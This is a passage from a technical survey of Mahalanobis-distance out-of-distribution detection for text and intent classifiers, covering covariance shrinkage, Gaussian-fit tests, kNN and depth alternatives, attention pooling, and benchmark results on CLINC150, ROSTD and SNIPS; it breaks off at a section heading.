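$$d_y^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

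Dividing by $\lambda_i$ makes each direction add 1 on average to the squared distance for ID text. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.06 in a direction with variance 4, but 25 in a direction with variance 0.01.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, used this form to investigate why the score worked well even though they considered the shared covariance implausible. Their reason was that a softmax layer compares embeddings largely by angle, which tends to spread the classes out like the spokes of a wheel, each stretched in a different direction.

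They defined two variants. The partial Mahalanobis distance sums over only some of the principal components. The marginal distance ignores the class labels and is measured from a single mean, using the covariance of all the ID embeddings around that mean. (Barkley and colleagues used this version with frozen language models.) They then repeated the test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, using a network with 512-dimensional embeddings.

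| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all components | 93.92 |
| Mahalanobis, components 1–9 | 88.09 |
| Mahalanobis, components 10–512 | 94.05 |
| Marginal, all components | 93.92 |
| Marginal, components 10–512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.33 |

The first nine components account for about 70% of the variance, but the score works just as well without them. Classification, by contrast, depends mostly on these components. A classifier that used only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

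A likely explanation is that training spreads the ID embeddings out in the few directions that separate the classes and leaves little variation in the rest. Training doesn't constrain unfamiliar inputs in the same way, so their embeddings deviate in directions where ID embeddings vary little. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in those directions, so a small deviation produces a large score. Podolskiy and colleagues saw this pattern on CLINC150 in a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not in the same model before fine-tuning.

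Combining the distance and the softmax should help if they use different information. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the marginal distance with ODIN, a refined version of MSP. They tested the combination on a network trained on images of 100 kinds of object, with images from another photo collection as the OOD data. ODIN alone reached an AUROC of 85.2%, the marginal distance 97.6% and the combination 98.9%.

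The low-variance directions don't always dominate, though. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) added the directions one at a time for a range of image models, starting from either the highest or the lowest variance. One model did best with mainly the low-variance directions. Some needed only a few of the high-variance ones, and others needed most of the directions.

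They also compared the ordinary score with the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the marginal distance $d_0^2(z)$:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_y d_y^2(z) - d_0^2(z).$$

The relative score measures how much better a class-specific Gaussian explains the embedding than one Gaussian fitted to all the classes together. Once the covariance has rescaled the space, any direction in which the class means coincide cancels out of the formula. The relative score therefore discards much of the information that Kamoi and Kobayashi found so useful. Even so, Janiak and colleagues found that it beat the ordinary score in most settings, especially for models that had not been fine-tuned on the ID data. The two findings may differ because Kamoi and Kobayashi's OOD data were house numbers, which look nothing like the ID photographs of animals and vehicles, whereas Janiak and colleagues' tests included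 images much closer to the ID classes.

*MahaVar* (2026) observes that a familiar image tends to be much closer to one class than to the others, so it also uses the variance of the distances across classes.

### Testing the Gaussian assumption

If the assumptions were true, the squared distance from an ID text to the mean of its own class would follow a chi-square distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $D$ and variance $2D$. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base produce embeddings with 768 dimensions, so ID texts would score about 768 on average, with a standard deviation of about 39, and 95% would score below about 834. A developer could then set the threshold from a chi-square table without scoring any held-out text.

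A quantile-quantile plot is the usual way to check whether the distances follow a chi-square distribution. It plots the sorted distances against the values the distribution predicts, and if the distances follow the distribution, the points lie on a diagonal line. In *Regression Augmentation With Data-Driven Segmentation* (2025), which doesn't deal with text, most data points follow the line closely and a flagged minority rise above it. *QAEncoder* (2024) applies the same check to embeddings of questions put to a question-answering system.

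Formal tests of normality can be misleading in high dimensions. *QAEncoder* reports that the Henze-Zirkler test, a standard test of multivariate normality, often rejected normality for samples drawn from a 768-dimensional Gaussian when the sample was too small. Testing one coordinate at a time avoids this problem, but each coordinate can look Gaussian even when the joint distribution is not.

With those cautions, tests on image classifiers mostly count against the Gaussian assumption. *Igeood* (2022) tested each coordinate separately and found that the values were roughly Gaussian in a network's earlier layers but sometimes not in its last block, whose output most detectors use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) rejected normality for the logits of a handwritten-digit classifier. Those logits have only ten dimensions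 and each test used hundreds of samples, so a shortage of data is less likely to explain the rejection.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) also linked failures of the assumption to failures of detection. It compared two image models on the same near-OOD dataset. SwinV2 had a higher classification accuracy than the vision transformer ViT-augreg, 87.1% against 84.5%, but its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was worse, at 58.2% against 31.3%.

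The two models' embeddings differed mainly in how much their lengths varied. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors from one class have about the same length. This was roughly true of ViT-augreg's embeddings, but the lengths of SwinV2's varied widely both within and between classes. The classes also didn't share a covariance. On a measure of how far each class's variance departs from the pooled variance, SwinV2 scored 0.26 and ViT-augreg 0.05.

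These violations distort the ranking of inputs. For SwinV2, short embeddings got low scores and long ones got high scores, whether the images were ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short embeddings, so the detector accepted them. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors can fail on black or other single-colour images, which produce little activity in the network.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before estimating the means and covariance:

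$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

With normalisation, SwinV2's variance measure fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the model failed none of the 17 synthetic noise tests, down from 10. Across 44 image models and five OOD datasets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalisation helped 41 of the models. Two of the three exceptions were from the ViT-augreg family, whose feature lengths caused few problems to begin with. Normalisation also reduced the average FPR95 of the relative Mahalanobis score from 41.8% to 38.9%.

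Janiak and colleagues generalised the remedy by dividing the embedding $z$ by $\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}$, so that $\beta = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length. The best $\beta$ varied between models, and they proposed choosing it using only the geometry of the in-distribution embeddings.

There is less evidence for language models. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted one Gaussian to the token embeddings at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, then used the distances to pick out the unacceptable sentence, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", from a pair. The paper acknowledges earlier evidence that such embeddings are sometimes not Gaussian, but replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, or with a method that learns a boundary around the data, did not significantly improve the results. With RoBERTa, the single Gaussian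 picked out the unacceptable sentence 83.0% of the time.

Li and colleagues also found that distance partly reflects how rare a word is. In the lower layers, rare words lay farther from the centre of the Gaussian than common ones, but this effect weakened in the upper layers. A detector that uses lower layers might therefore flag an ordinary banking request because it contains an unusual name.

A detector can work well even when the Gaussian fits poorly. AUROC depends only on whether OOD texts tend to score higher than ID texts, which doesn't require the scores to follow the chi-square law. A threshold taken from that law is much more sensitive to a poor fit. If ID embeddings have heavier tails than a Gaussian, many more than 5% of ID texts can exceed 834. The usual practice of setting the threshold from held-out ID scores avoids this problem. *Proof Perplexity* (2026), which measures distances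 between embeddings of steps in mathematical proofs, instead replaces the chi-square law with an F distribution and adjusts its tail to match the observed distances.

### Estimating the covariance from few examples

A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions contains 295,296 separate numbers, and a new chatbot may have only a few dozen labelled requests to estimate them from. Talur, Smirnov and Missault studied this case in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2023). They compared their method with scores from 2021 or earlier.

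With $n$ training texts, the estimated covariance can have non-zero variance in at most $n-1$ directions. ROSTD has 12 intents, so five examples of each give 60 texts and at most 59 such directions. The estimated variance in the other 709 is zero, so the matrix is singular: inverting it would require dividing by zero. The standard workaround, the pseudoinverse, leaves those directions out of the sum, even if they are the ones in which OOD text stands out.

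In the two-dimensional example, suppose the only training points are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The estimated variances are then 4 and 0, so the pseudoinverse gives the point (0, 1.5) a score of 0, as if it were perfectly typical. Its score with the true covariance was 9.

Talur and colleagues tested whether the covariance estimate was the problem. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples per intent from ROSTD, then estimated the covariance from either those 60 texts or the full training set of about 30,000. With the same fine-tuned network, the larger sample raised AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9% and cut the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 38% to 4%. Fine-tuning on the full training set as well raised AUROC only to 99.8%, so the embeddings were already good enough after five examples per intent. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 texts, which are too few to make the covariance matrix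 invertible, so the score can work well without an invertible matrix.

A developer with 60 texts doesn't have the other 30,000, so Talur and colleagues turned to shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance $\Sigma_m$ with a simple matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_m + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_m)}{D}\,I.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_m)/D$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.1. Every direction now has some variance, so the matrix has an inverse. In the two-point example, the variances become 3.8 and 0.2. The point (0, 1.5) scores 11.25 and the point (3, 0) scores 2.4, fairly close to the true values of 9 and 2.25.

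They also tried the Ledoit-Wolf method, which calculates $\alpha$ from the data, and a simpler estimate that keeps each dimension's variance but sets all the correlations to zero. The table gives the AUROC of each method with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 random choices of examples.

| ID data | Training texts | Standard | Shrinkage | Ledoit-Wolf | No correlations | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
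| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 |

Shrinkage raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on ROSTD by more than nine points over the standard estimate, but the result was only half a point higher than that of energy, which requires no covariance. Results varied by about three points depending on which examples were randomly chosen, so the half-point advantage is not convincing. Shrinkage makes the Mahalanobis score usable with very little data, but not clearly better than the alternatives.

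The benefit of shrinkage also disappears with more data. On CLINC150 with ten examples per intent (1,500 texts), the standard estimate and shrinkage both reached an AUROC of 96.1%. Even the estimate that ignores correlations performed well on the small datasets, which suggests that, with little data, having some variance in every direction matters more than knowing how the dimensions vary together.

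Detection became harder as the number of intents grew, whichever estimate was used. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of CLINC150 intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an OOD request to the nearest class mean fell by 20%, because an OOD request is more likely to be near a class mean when there are more of them.

### Nearest neighbours, cosine similarity and data depth

Some scores avoid both the Gaussian assumption and the inverse covariance. The kNN score is the distance from a text's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the ID training embeddings, $z_{(k)}$:

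$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

kNN makes no assumption about the shape of a class. A class could form a curve or two separate clumps, and texts close to it would still score low. However, kNN needs more storage and dense training data. For the 15,000 training texts of CLINC150, it stores about 11.5 million numbers, while the Mahalanobis score stores about 0.7 million for the 150 means and the covariance matrix. Euclidean distance also doesn't magnify low-variance directions, so kNN can miss a small but unusual shift when the neighbours are far apart.

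A cosine score compares only the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths. Using the most similar training embedding, it is

$$s_{\cos}(x) = 1 - \max_i \frac{z^\top z_i}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert z_i \rVert}.$$

If two embeddings $u$ and $v$ have length 1, then $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2u^\top v$, so ranking neighbours by Euclidean distance is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity. As Müller and Hein point out, kNN on normalised embeddings is therefore a search by cosine similarity.

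Across 44 image models, kNN on normalised embeddings had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, worse than the Mahalanobis score without normalisation (42.5%) or with it (34.9%). So normalising away the embeddings' length helps, and so does rescaling by the covariance. On a smaller image dataset with 100 classes, kNN (50.9%) was slightly better than the unnormalised Mahalanobis score (52.5%), but the normalised Mahalanobis score (44.1%) was better than both.

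Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) tested another alternative on fine-tuned text classifiers in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. Their score is based on data depth, which measures how central a point is in a cloud of data. They project the ID embeddings of the predicted class and the new embedding onto many random directions. In each direction, they calculate the share of ID embeddings on each side of the new one and take the smaller share. The average of these smaller shares is close to 1/2 at the centre of the cloud and 0 for a point outside it in every direction. The calculation uses only rank order, so it doesn't need a covariance matrix.

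Across more than 51,000 configurations of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the method from Colombo and colleagues raised AUROC by about three points over earlier methods. Part of the gain may come from the embeddings, which they also averaged over all layers for each text, while the Mahalanobis scores in earlier work on text used only the last layer.

### Keeping the information in individual tokens

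All of these scores start from a single vector per text. If that vector is the average of the token embeddings, it can lose the information that makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

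Their method replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. For a learned vector $w$, token $t$ with embedding $z_t$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours tokens that align with $w$. AP-OOD uses several such vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$, called heads. For each head $j$, it pools the tokens of the new text into $\bar z_j$ and the tokens of the whole training corpus into $m_j$, then adds up the squared differences:

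$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(w_j^\top \bar z_j - w_j^\top m_j\right)^2.$$

In the example, with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the two tokens of an ID text have products with $w$ of 2 and −2. The first token gets nearly all the weight, so the pooled value is about 1.9, the same as for the whole corpus. Both tokens of an OOD text have a product of 0, so its pooled value is 0. The squared difference from the corpus value is therefore about 3.7 for OOD text and 0 for ID text.

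If $\beta = 0$, all tokens get equal weight. The formula can then reproduce the Mahalanobis distance exactly if there are as many heads as dimensions and each $w_j$ points along a different principal component with length $1/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. AP-OOD therefore generalises the Mahalanobis distance, but it learns its vectors from the ID text rather than computing them from a covariance matrix. Training makes the distances of ID texts small and penalises short vectors, because setting every $w_j$ to zero would make all distances zero, for ID and OOD texts alike.

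Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a transformer that summarises text, after fine-tuning on BBC news articles. The table shows FPR95 for embeddings of the input texts. Deep SVDD, one of the comparison methods, trains a small network to map ID embeddings near a central point.

| OOD text | kNN (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | Deep SVDD (%) | AP-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 99.4 | 92.2 | 74.2 | 12.9 |
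| Articles from 38 news publications | 88.5 | 64.0 | 36.1 | 5.8 |
| Reddit posts | 51.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Casual dialogues | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 60.6 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 4.7 |

The Mahalanobis score caught nearly all the Reddit posts and dialogues, so AP-OOD's advantage comes from news articles by other publishers, whose averaged embeddings are much like those of BBC articles. Hofmann and colleagues gave AP-OOD about as many parameters as the covariance matrix has entries, so the extra accuracy did not require a larger detector. With embeddings of the generated summaries instead of the inputs, AP-OOD did best (16.3%), and kNN (39.0%) did slightly better than the Mahalanobis score (41.5%).

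The gains were much smaller for a model that translates English into French. With input embeddings, mean FPR95 was 80.5% for the Mahalanobis score, 80.3% for kNN and 75.3% for AP-OOD. AP-OOD's best result was 70.4%, with output embeddings, so it still accepted most of the OOD text.

Fine-tuned text classifiers may also gain less than the summariser did. Many use the vector of the special token at the start of the text, which the transformer has already built as an attention-weighted mixture of the other tokens. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference in detection between that vector and a plain average. The only classifier in Hofmann and colleagues' main experiments identifies machines from sound recordings, and AP-OOD reduced its FPR95 from 36.4% with MSP to 22.4%.

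## Tests of embedding distance on intent classification

Intent data is a demanding test for the Mahalanobis score because out-of-scope requests are short, everyday messages that look much like the supported ones. Podolskiy and colleagues trained several classifiers on the intents of CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, then computed both MSP and Mahalanobis scores from each trained network. They used no OOD text in training and chose the training settings for intent accuracy alone. The table gives AUROC (%), averaged over ten runs. The convolutional network (CNN) and the LSTM start from GloVe word vectors.

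| Classifier and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD, 12 intents | ROSTD, 3 broad intents | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words, MSP | 91.5 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| LSTM, MSP | 90.9 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| CNN, MSP | 94.1 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 93.7 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score did best on every dataset. On CLINC150, switching RoBERTa from MSP to Mahalanobis cut FPR95 from 12.5% to 7.3%. With a threshold that accepts 95% of valid requests, the classifier would accept about 73 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries instead of 125. The false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 11.6% to 6.8%.

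### How much comes from the encoder and how much from the score

On CLINC150, most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Replacing the CNN with RoBERTa raised AUROC by 3.0 points when scoring with MSP and 3.2 when scoring with Mahalanobis. Replacing MSP with Mahalanobis raised AUROC by 1.1 points for the CNN and 1.3 for RoBERTa.

The gain in AUROC points understates how much the score helps RoBERTa, though, because RoBERTa had little room left to improve. The share of wrongly ranked pairs fell by nearly half for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 1.6%, and by less than a fifth for the CNN, from 5.9% to 4.8%.

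The distance also isn't reliably better for the CNN. On CLINC150 it lowered the CNN's false alarm rate from 26.4% to 16.4% but raised its FPR95 from 24.4% to 27.8%. On SNIPS it lowered AUROC by 6.6 points, and results varied widely between runs. How well the Mahalanobis score works therefore depends on the network's embeddings, and it worked well with RoBERTa's on all three datasets.

Both scores come from the same network, so differences between encoders do not affect their comparison. Comparing encoders again mixes the effects of architecture, size and pretraining. The difference can be large even between two pretrained transformers. With the Mahalanobis score, BERT-base reached 97.3% on CLINC150, so moving from BERT to RoBERTa gained about as much as changing RoBERTa's score did. Podolskiy and colleagues credit RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining text, but did not test that explanation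 separately.

A second group, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021), found the same ordering of scores in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on CLINC150 and averaged the results of ten runs. Replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 95.2% to 96.9% and cut its FPR95 from 22.4% to 11.8%. BERT's FPR95 fell from 22.0% to 12.7%.

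The distance helped more here than in Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments, mainly because MSP performed much worse here. Shen and colleagues trained for three passes with standard settings, whereas Podolskiy and colleagues tuned their settings. The benefit of using the distance therefore depends partly on how well the classifier was trained.

Shen and colleagues also tested OOD text from entirely different domains and found a far larger gain. With SNIPS as ID data and questions about air travel as OOD data, RoBERTa's FPR95 fell from 47.4% with MSP to 2.2% with Mahalanobis. With their own collection of questions about films as ID data and SNIPS as OOD data, it fell from 47.5% to 15.4%.

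### The geometry of the embeddings

To learn why the distance works so well with RoBERTa, Podolskiy and colleagues measured how the classes are arranged in the embedding space. They used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A class's centroid is the mean of its embeddings. The number after ± is the spread.

| Network and data | Cosine between centroids | Centroid length | Cosine between a text and its centroid |
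|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, CLINC150 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 19.75 ± 0.23 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa, ROSTD | −0.05 ± 0.13 | 18.09 ± 0.36 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa, SNIPS | −0.16 ± 0.12 | 18.57 ± 0.64 | 0.98 |
| CNN, CLINC150 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 23.07 ± 1.38 | 0.92 |
| CNN, ROSTD | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 19.12 ± 1.11 | 0.96 |
| CNN, SNIPS | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 18.29 ± 1.08 | 0.99 |

On CLINC150, RoBERTa's 150 centroids are nearly perpendicular to one another, and their lengths vary by about 1%. The CNN's centroids are about 70 degrees apart on average, and their lengths vary by 6%.

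RoBERTa and the CNN both form tight clusters, so tightness alone can't explain RoBERTa's advantage. The CNN's clusters were tightest on SNIPS, the dataset on which the Mahalanobis score performed worst for the CNN.

RoBERTa's arrangement resembles neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes this pattern as the embeddings of each class shrinking towards their mean, while the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. For $K$ classes, the cosine between any two means approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.007 for 150 intents and −0.09 for 12. Podolskiy and colleagues measured 0.00 and −0.05. The match is only rough, because the theory's prediction applies to angles measured from the average of all the class means.

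The 150 centroids span at most 150 of the 768 dimensions in RoBERTa-base's embedding space. Since ID texts lie close to their centroids, their embeddings barely vary in the remaining directions, so the Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences along them.

Podolskiy and colleagues split each test query's distance into the contributions of individual principal components. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, the components after the 150th clearly separated OOD queries from ID queries. This pattern was absent in the CNN and in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. *NECO* (2023) reports a related effect in image classifiers, where the mean of the OOD embeddings becomes closer to perpendicular to each class mean as training continues.

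The evidence for this explanation is so far only correlational. The networks that differ in geometry also differ in many other ways, and none of these studies changed the geometry alone to see whether detection changed too.

### Euclidean distance and distilled models

If the signal lies in directions that ID text hardly uses, a distance that treats all directions alike should do worse. Podolskiy and colleagues found that Euclidean distance performed far worse than the Mahalanobis score on fine-tuned RoBERTa. Ignoring the class labels in the Mahalanobis score, or summing over only its later components, made little difference.

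Podolskiy and colleagues also tested distilled models such as DistilBERT. Distillation made MSP worse but left the Mahalanobis score almost unchanged. This is a practical advantage of the Mahalanobis score, since companies often deploy distilled models on phones and other small devices. Larger models detected OOD text better on CLINC150, though the difference was slight on ROSTD.

### The amount of training data

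When Podolskiy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of CLINC150, detection performance fell less with Mahalanobis scores than with MSP, and it fell least with the Mahalanobis version that ignores class labels. Talur and colleagues found the opposite on some of the same datasets, using the ordinary covariance estimate and ten examples per intent.

| ID data | Training texts | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | MSP AUROC (%) |
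|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 30 | 87.2 | 94.6 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 50 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 120 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.3 |

The two findings are compatible because all the classes share one covariance matrix, so the total number of training texts matters more than the number per intent. CLINC150 has so many intents that a tenth of its training set is still 1,500 texts. A new chatbot with five intents and ten examples of each has only 50, so the Mahalanobis score is a poor choice there without the shrinkage correction.

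### Which requests the detector gets wrong

Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 were mistakes in the dataset's labels. Most of the others involve requests close in meaning to supported ones. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as an example of it. The two requests share a subject and most of their vocabulary but call for different actions. Podolskiy and colleagues consider such pairs, where an assistant supports only one of two related actions, the hardest cases for the method.

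The same problem explains why results on SNIPS vary so much. RoBERTa's FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score averaged 11.2%, with a spread of 10.5 points. SNIPS has separate intents for finding film screenings and for finding creative works such as books and films. If the random split keeps the screenings intent as ID and makes the creative-works intent OOD, detection drops sharply, because training on the five or so remaining intents does little to teach the network the difference. An average over splits therefore hides how detection depends on which intents a system supports.

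On ROSTD, the detector made a different kind of error by rejecting valid test requests that used words rare or absent in the training requests. Here it is reacting to vocabulary, so it turns away users who phrase a request for a supported service unusually.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from detectors that had no intent labels. A detector using one layer of BERT accepted "can you tell me how to solve simple algebraic equations with one variable", probably because many supported requests begin with "can you tell me how to". A detector using Mahalanobis distances from all the layers rejected it. Both detectors, and a third based on word frequencies, accepted "what oil is best for chicken". CLINC150 has intents for recipes and cooking times, so this question resembles supported requests in words and subject.

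### Using more than one layer

Shen and colleagues tried to improve the score by adding up distances from every layer of the network, each with its own class means and covariance. Lee and colleagues had combined layers in this way for images, but Shen and colleagues report that a direct sum made detection much worse with transformers. Their remedy was to pass the embedding from each earlier layer through the function tanh, which squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1:

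$$s(x) = s_{\text{Maha}}\big(z^{(n)}\big) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{n-1} s_{\text{Maha}}\big(\tanh z^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Here $z^{(\ell)}$ is the embedding from layer $\ell$, and $z^{(n)}$ is the input to the classification layer. The Mahalanobis distance already corrects for differences in scale, so tanh probably helps by limiting extreme coordinates.

On CLINC150, summing over the layers raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 96.9% to 97.9% and lowered its FPR95 from 11.8% to 9.5%. BERT's FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. But Podolskiy and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR95 of 7.3% with a single layer of RoBERTa. When Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa with a classification layer modified to reduce overconfidence, the last layer alone reached an AUROC of 98.1%, and adding the other layers raised it by only 0.1 points. The other layers seem to help mainly by compensating for a weaker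 last layer, rather than by adding information of their own.

Xu and colleagues combined layers to detect OOD text without any intent labels. They left BERT and RoBERTa frozen and measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from a single mean of all the ID texts at each of the 12 layers. They then gave the 12 distances to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the ID data.

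On CLINC150, a boundary drawn around the Mahalanobis distances from 12 layers reached an AUROC of 76.7% with BERT and 78.6% with RoBERTa. The same kind of boundary drawn around the raw embeddings of any single layer reached at most 64.6%. Most of that improvement came from the covariance, because replacing the 12 Mahalanobis distances with Euclidean ones gave only 55.3% and 56.9%. Barkley and colleagues got 79.1% from frozen BERT with one embedding per text, which also suggests that the number of layers matters little.

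Xu and colleagues raised RoBERTa's result to 84.4% by training it further without intent labels. They trained it to predict hidden words in the ID requests, then to tell those requests from sentences in books and Wikipedia. Frozen RoBERTa scored 99.8% without this training when the ID data were film reviews and the OOD data were text from other datasets. OOD detection is much harder on intent data, and the best result without labels is still well below what both groups obtained by fine-tuning on labelled intents.

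### Boundaries fitted to each intent

More recent work often replaces the single threshold with a separate boundary around each intent. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, accept a text into class $k$ if its embedding $z$ satisfies

$$\lVert A_k(z - c_k) \rVert \leq \Delta_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the class mean, $\Delta_k$ is the average distance of the class's training texts from it, and $A_k$ is a matrix learned for that class. Squaring the left side gives $(z-c_k)^\top A_k^\top A_k (z-c_k)$. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance in which $A_k^\top A_k$ takes the place of the inverse covariance, so each intent gets its own ellipsoid.

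Zou and colleagues trained BERT to pull embeddings of the same intent together and push different intents apart. They compared ellipsoids with spheres on CLINC150, treating a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known. They measured F1, averaged over the known intents and the unknown class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's texts that the system finds).

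| Share of intents known | Best sphere, F1 (%) | Ellipsoid, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| 50% | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| 75% | 89.3 | 90.2 |

The ellipsoids score one or two points higher, even though the spheres' size was chosen separately for each row. Podolskiy and colleagues found a much larger margin between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance. The measures differ, since this F1 also depends on how well known requests are sorted into the right intents. Training that makes every class compact may also reduce the benefit of changing the boundary's shape.

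A flexible shape is risky because each matrix has about 590,000 entries, while CLINC150 offers only 100 training requests per intent. Zou and colleagues therefore mixed embeddings from different intents to create artificial OOD examples, and penalised boundaries that came too close to these examples. When they instead used the training rule of an earlier spherical method, which has no artificial examples, F1 fell from 84.5% to 37.4% with 25% of the intents known.

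*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* uses a frozen encoder with 22 million parameters, so the detector needs no fine-tuning. It splits each intent into two clusters and measures a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between dimensions. It labels a request out of scope if the request lies outside every cluster's boundary. With 75% of the intents known, F1 for the out-of-scope class was 87.1% on CLINC150, against 86.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On Banking77, a set of 77 closely related banking intents, it was 86.5% against 69.4%.

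These gains are less impressive than they look. The researchers used some out-of-scope examples to choose the width of the boundaries. On CLINC150, they set each boundary at the mean distance plus half a standard deviation. If the distances were normally distributed, this would exclude about 31% of a cluster's own training texts. F1 on the known intents was only 66.3%, compared with 88.4% for the earlier method. The researchers attribute the low score to the small models that sort accepted requests into intents, but the narrow boundaries may also be rejecting many valid requests.

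### The score in a ready-made tool

*OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that trains text classifiers automatically. When every class has more than 80 examples, the library fine-tunes a transformer and detects OOD inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from a single mean. With BERT and no OOD examples from users, F1 for the OOD class was 43% on Banking77 and 76% on SNIPS. On two collections of requests to voice assistants, it was 38% (HWU64) and 52% (MASSIVE).

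F1 depends heavily on how common OOD text is, so those low scores can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 98%. Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD requests and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. With 1,000 requests of each kind, its F1 is 95%. With 1,000 valid requests and 50 OOD ones, it flags about 48 OOD requests and 50 valid ones, and its F1 is 64%. Arshinov and colleagues included only about as many OOD texts as there are examples of one large intent, so a low F1 is partly a result of the test's design.

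The problem may also lie in the threshold. The library sets it using strings of random letters, which are much easier to detect than requests for unsupported banking services. A threshold that separates gibberish from valid requests can still accept too much near-OOD text.

Giving the library real OOD examples as an extra class raised F1 for OOD text slightly on SNIPS, to 78%, but lowered it on the other three datasets, to 36% on Banking77, 28% on HWU64 and 47% on MASSIVE.

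## Experiments that measure detection before and after fine-tuning

Work on intent classification suggests that fine-tuning improves OOD detection. Podolskiy and colleagues, for example, found that some directions in RoBERTa's embedding space separated out-of-scope requests from in-scope ones only after fine-tuning. Other work suggests that fine-tuning makes detection much worse. Comparing one network before and after fine-tuning is a good way to investigate this, because the architecture, the number of parameters and the pretraining text all stay the same.

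### Frozen and fine-tuned RoBERTa

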